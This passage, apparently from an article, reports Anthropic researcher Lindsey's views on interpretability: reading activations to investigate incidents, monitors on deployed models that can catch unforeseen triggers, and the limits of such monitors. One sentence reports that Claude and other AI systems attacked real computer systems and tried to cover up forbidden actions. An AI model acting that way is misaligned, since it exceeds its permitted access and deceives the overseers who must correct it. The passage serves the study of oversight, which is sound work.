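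Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Some of the team's basic research now describes models' internals at other levels of abstraction, without breaking everything down into small components. Part of the reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading activations is enough for this purpose, because an investigator already has the input and can run it again.

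Monitoring a model in use also avoids the need to predict its behaviour on untried inputs. If the model receives a trigger that no tester thought of, a monitor can read its activations at that moment. But the monitor must detect the danger in time, and monitoring can't show before release that no trigger exists.

According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving easier than explaining whole networks. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors for deployed models. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
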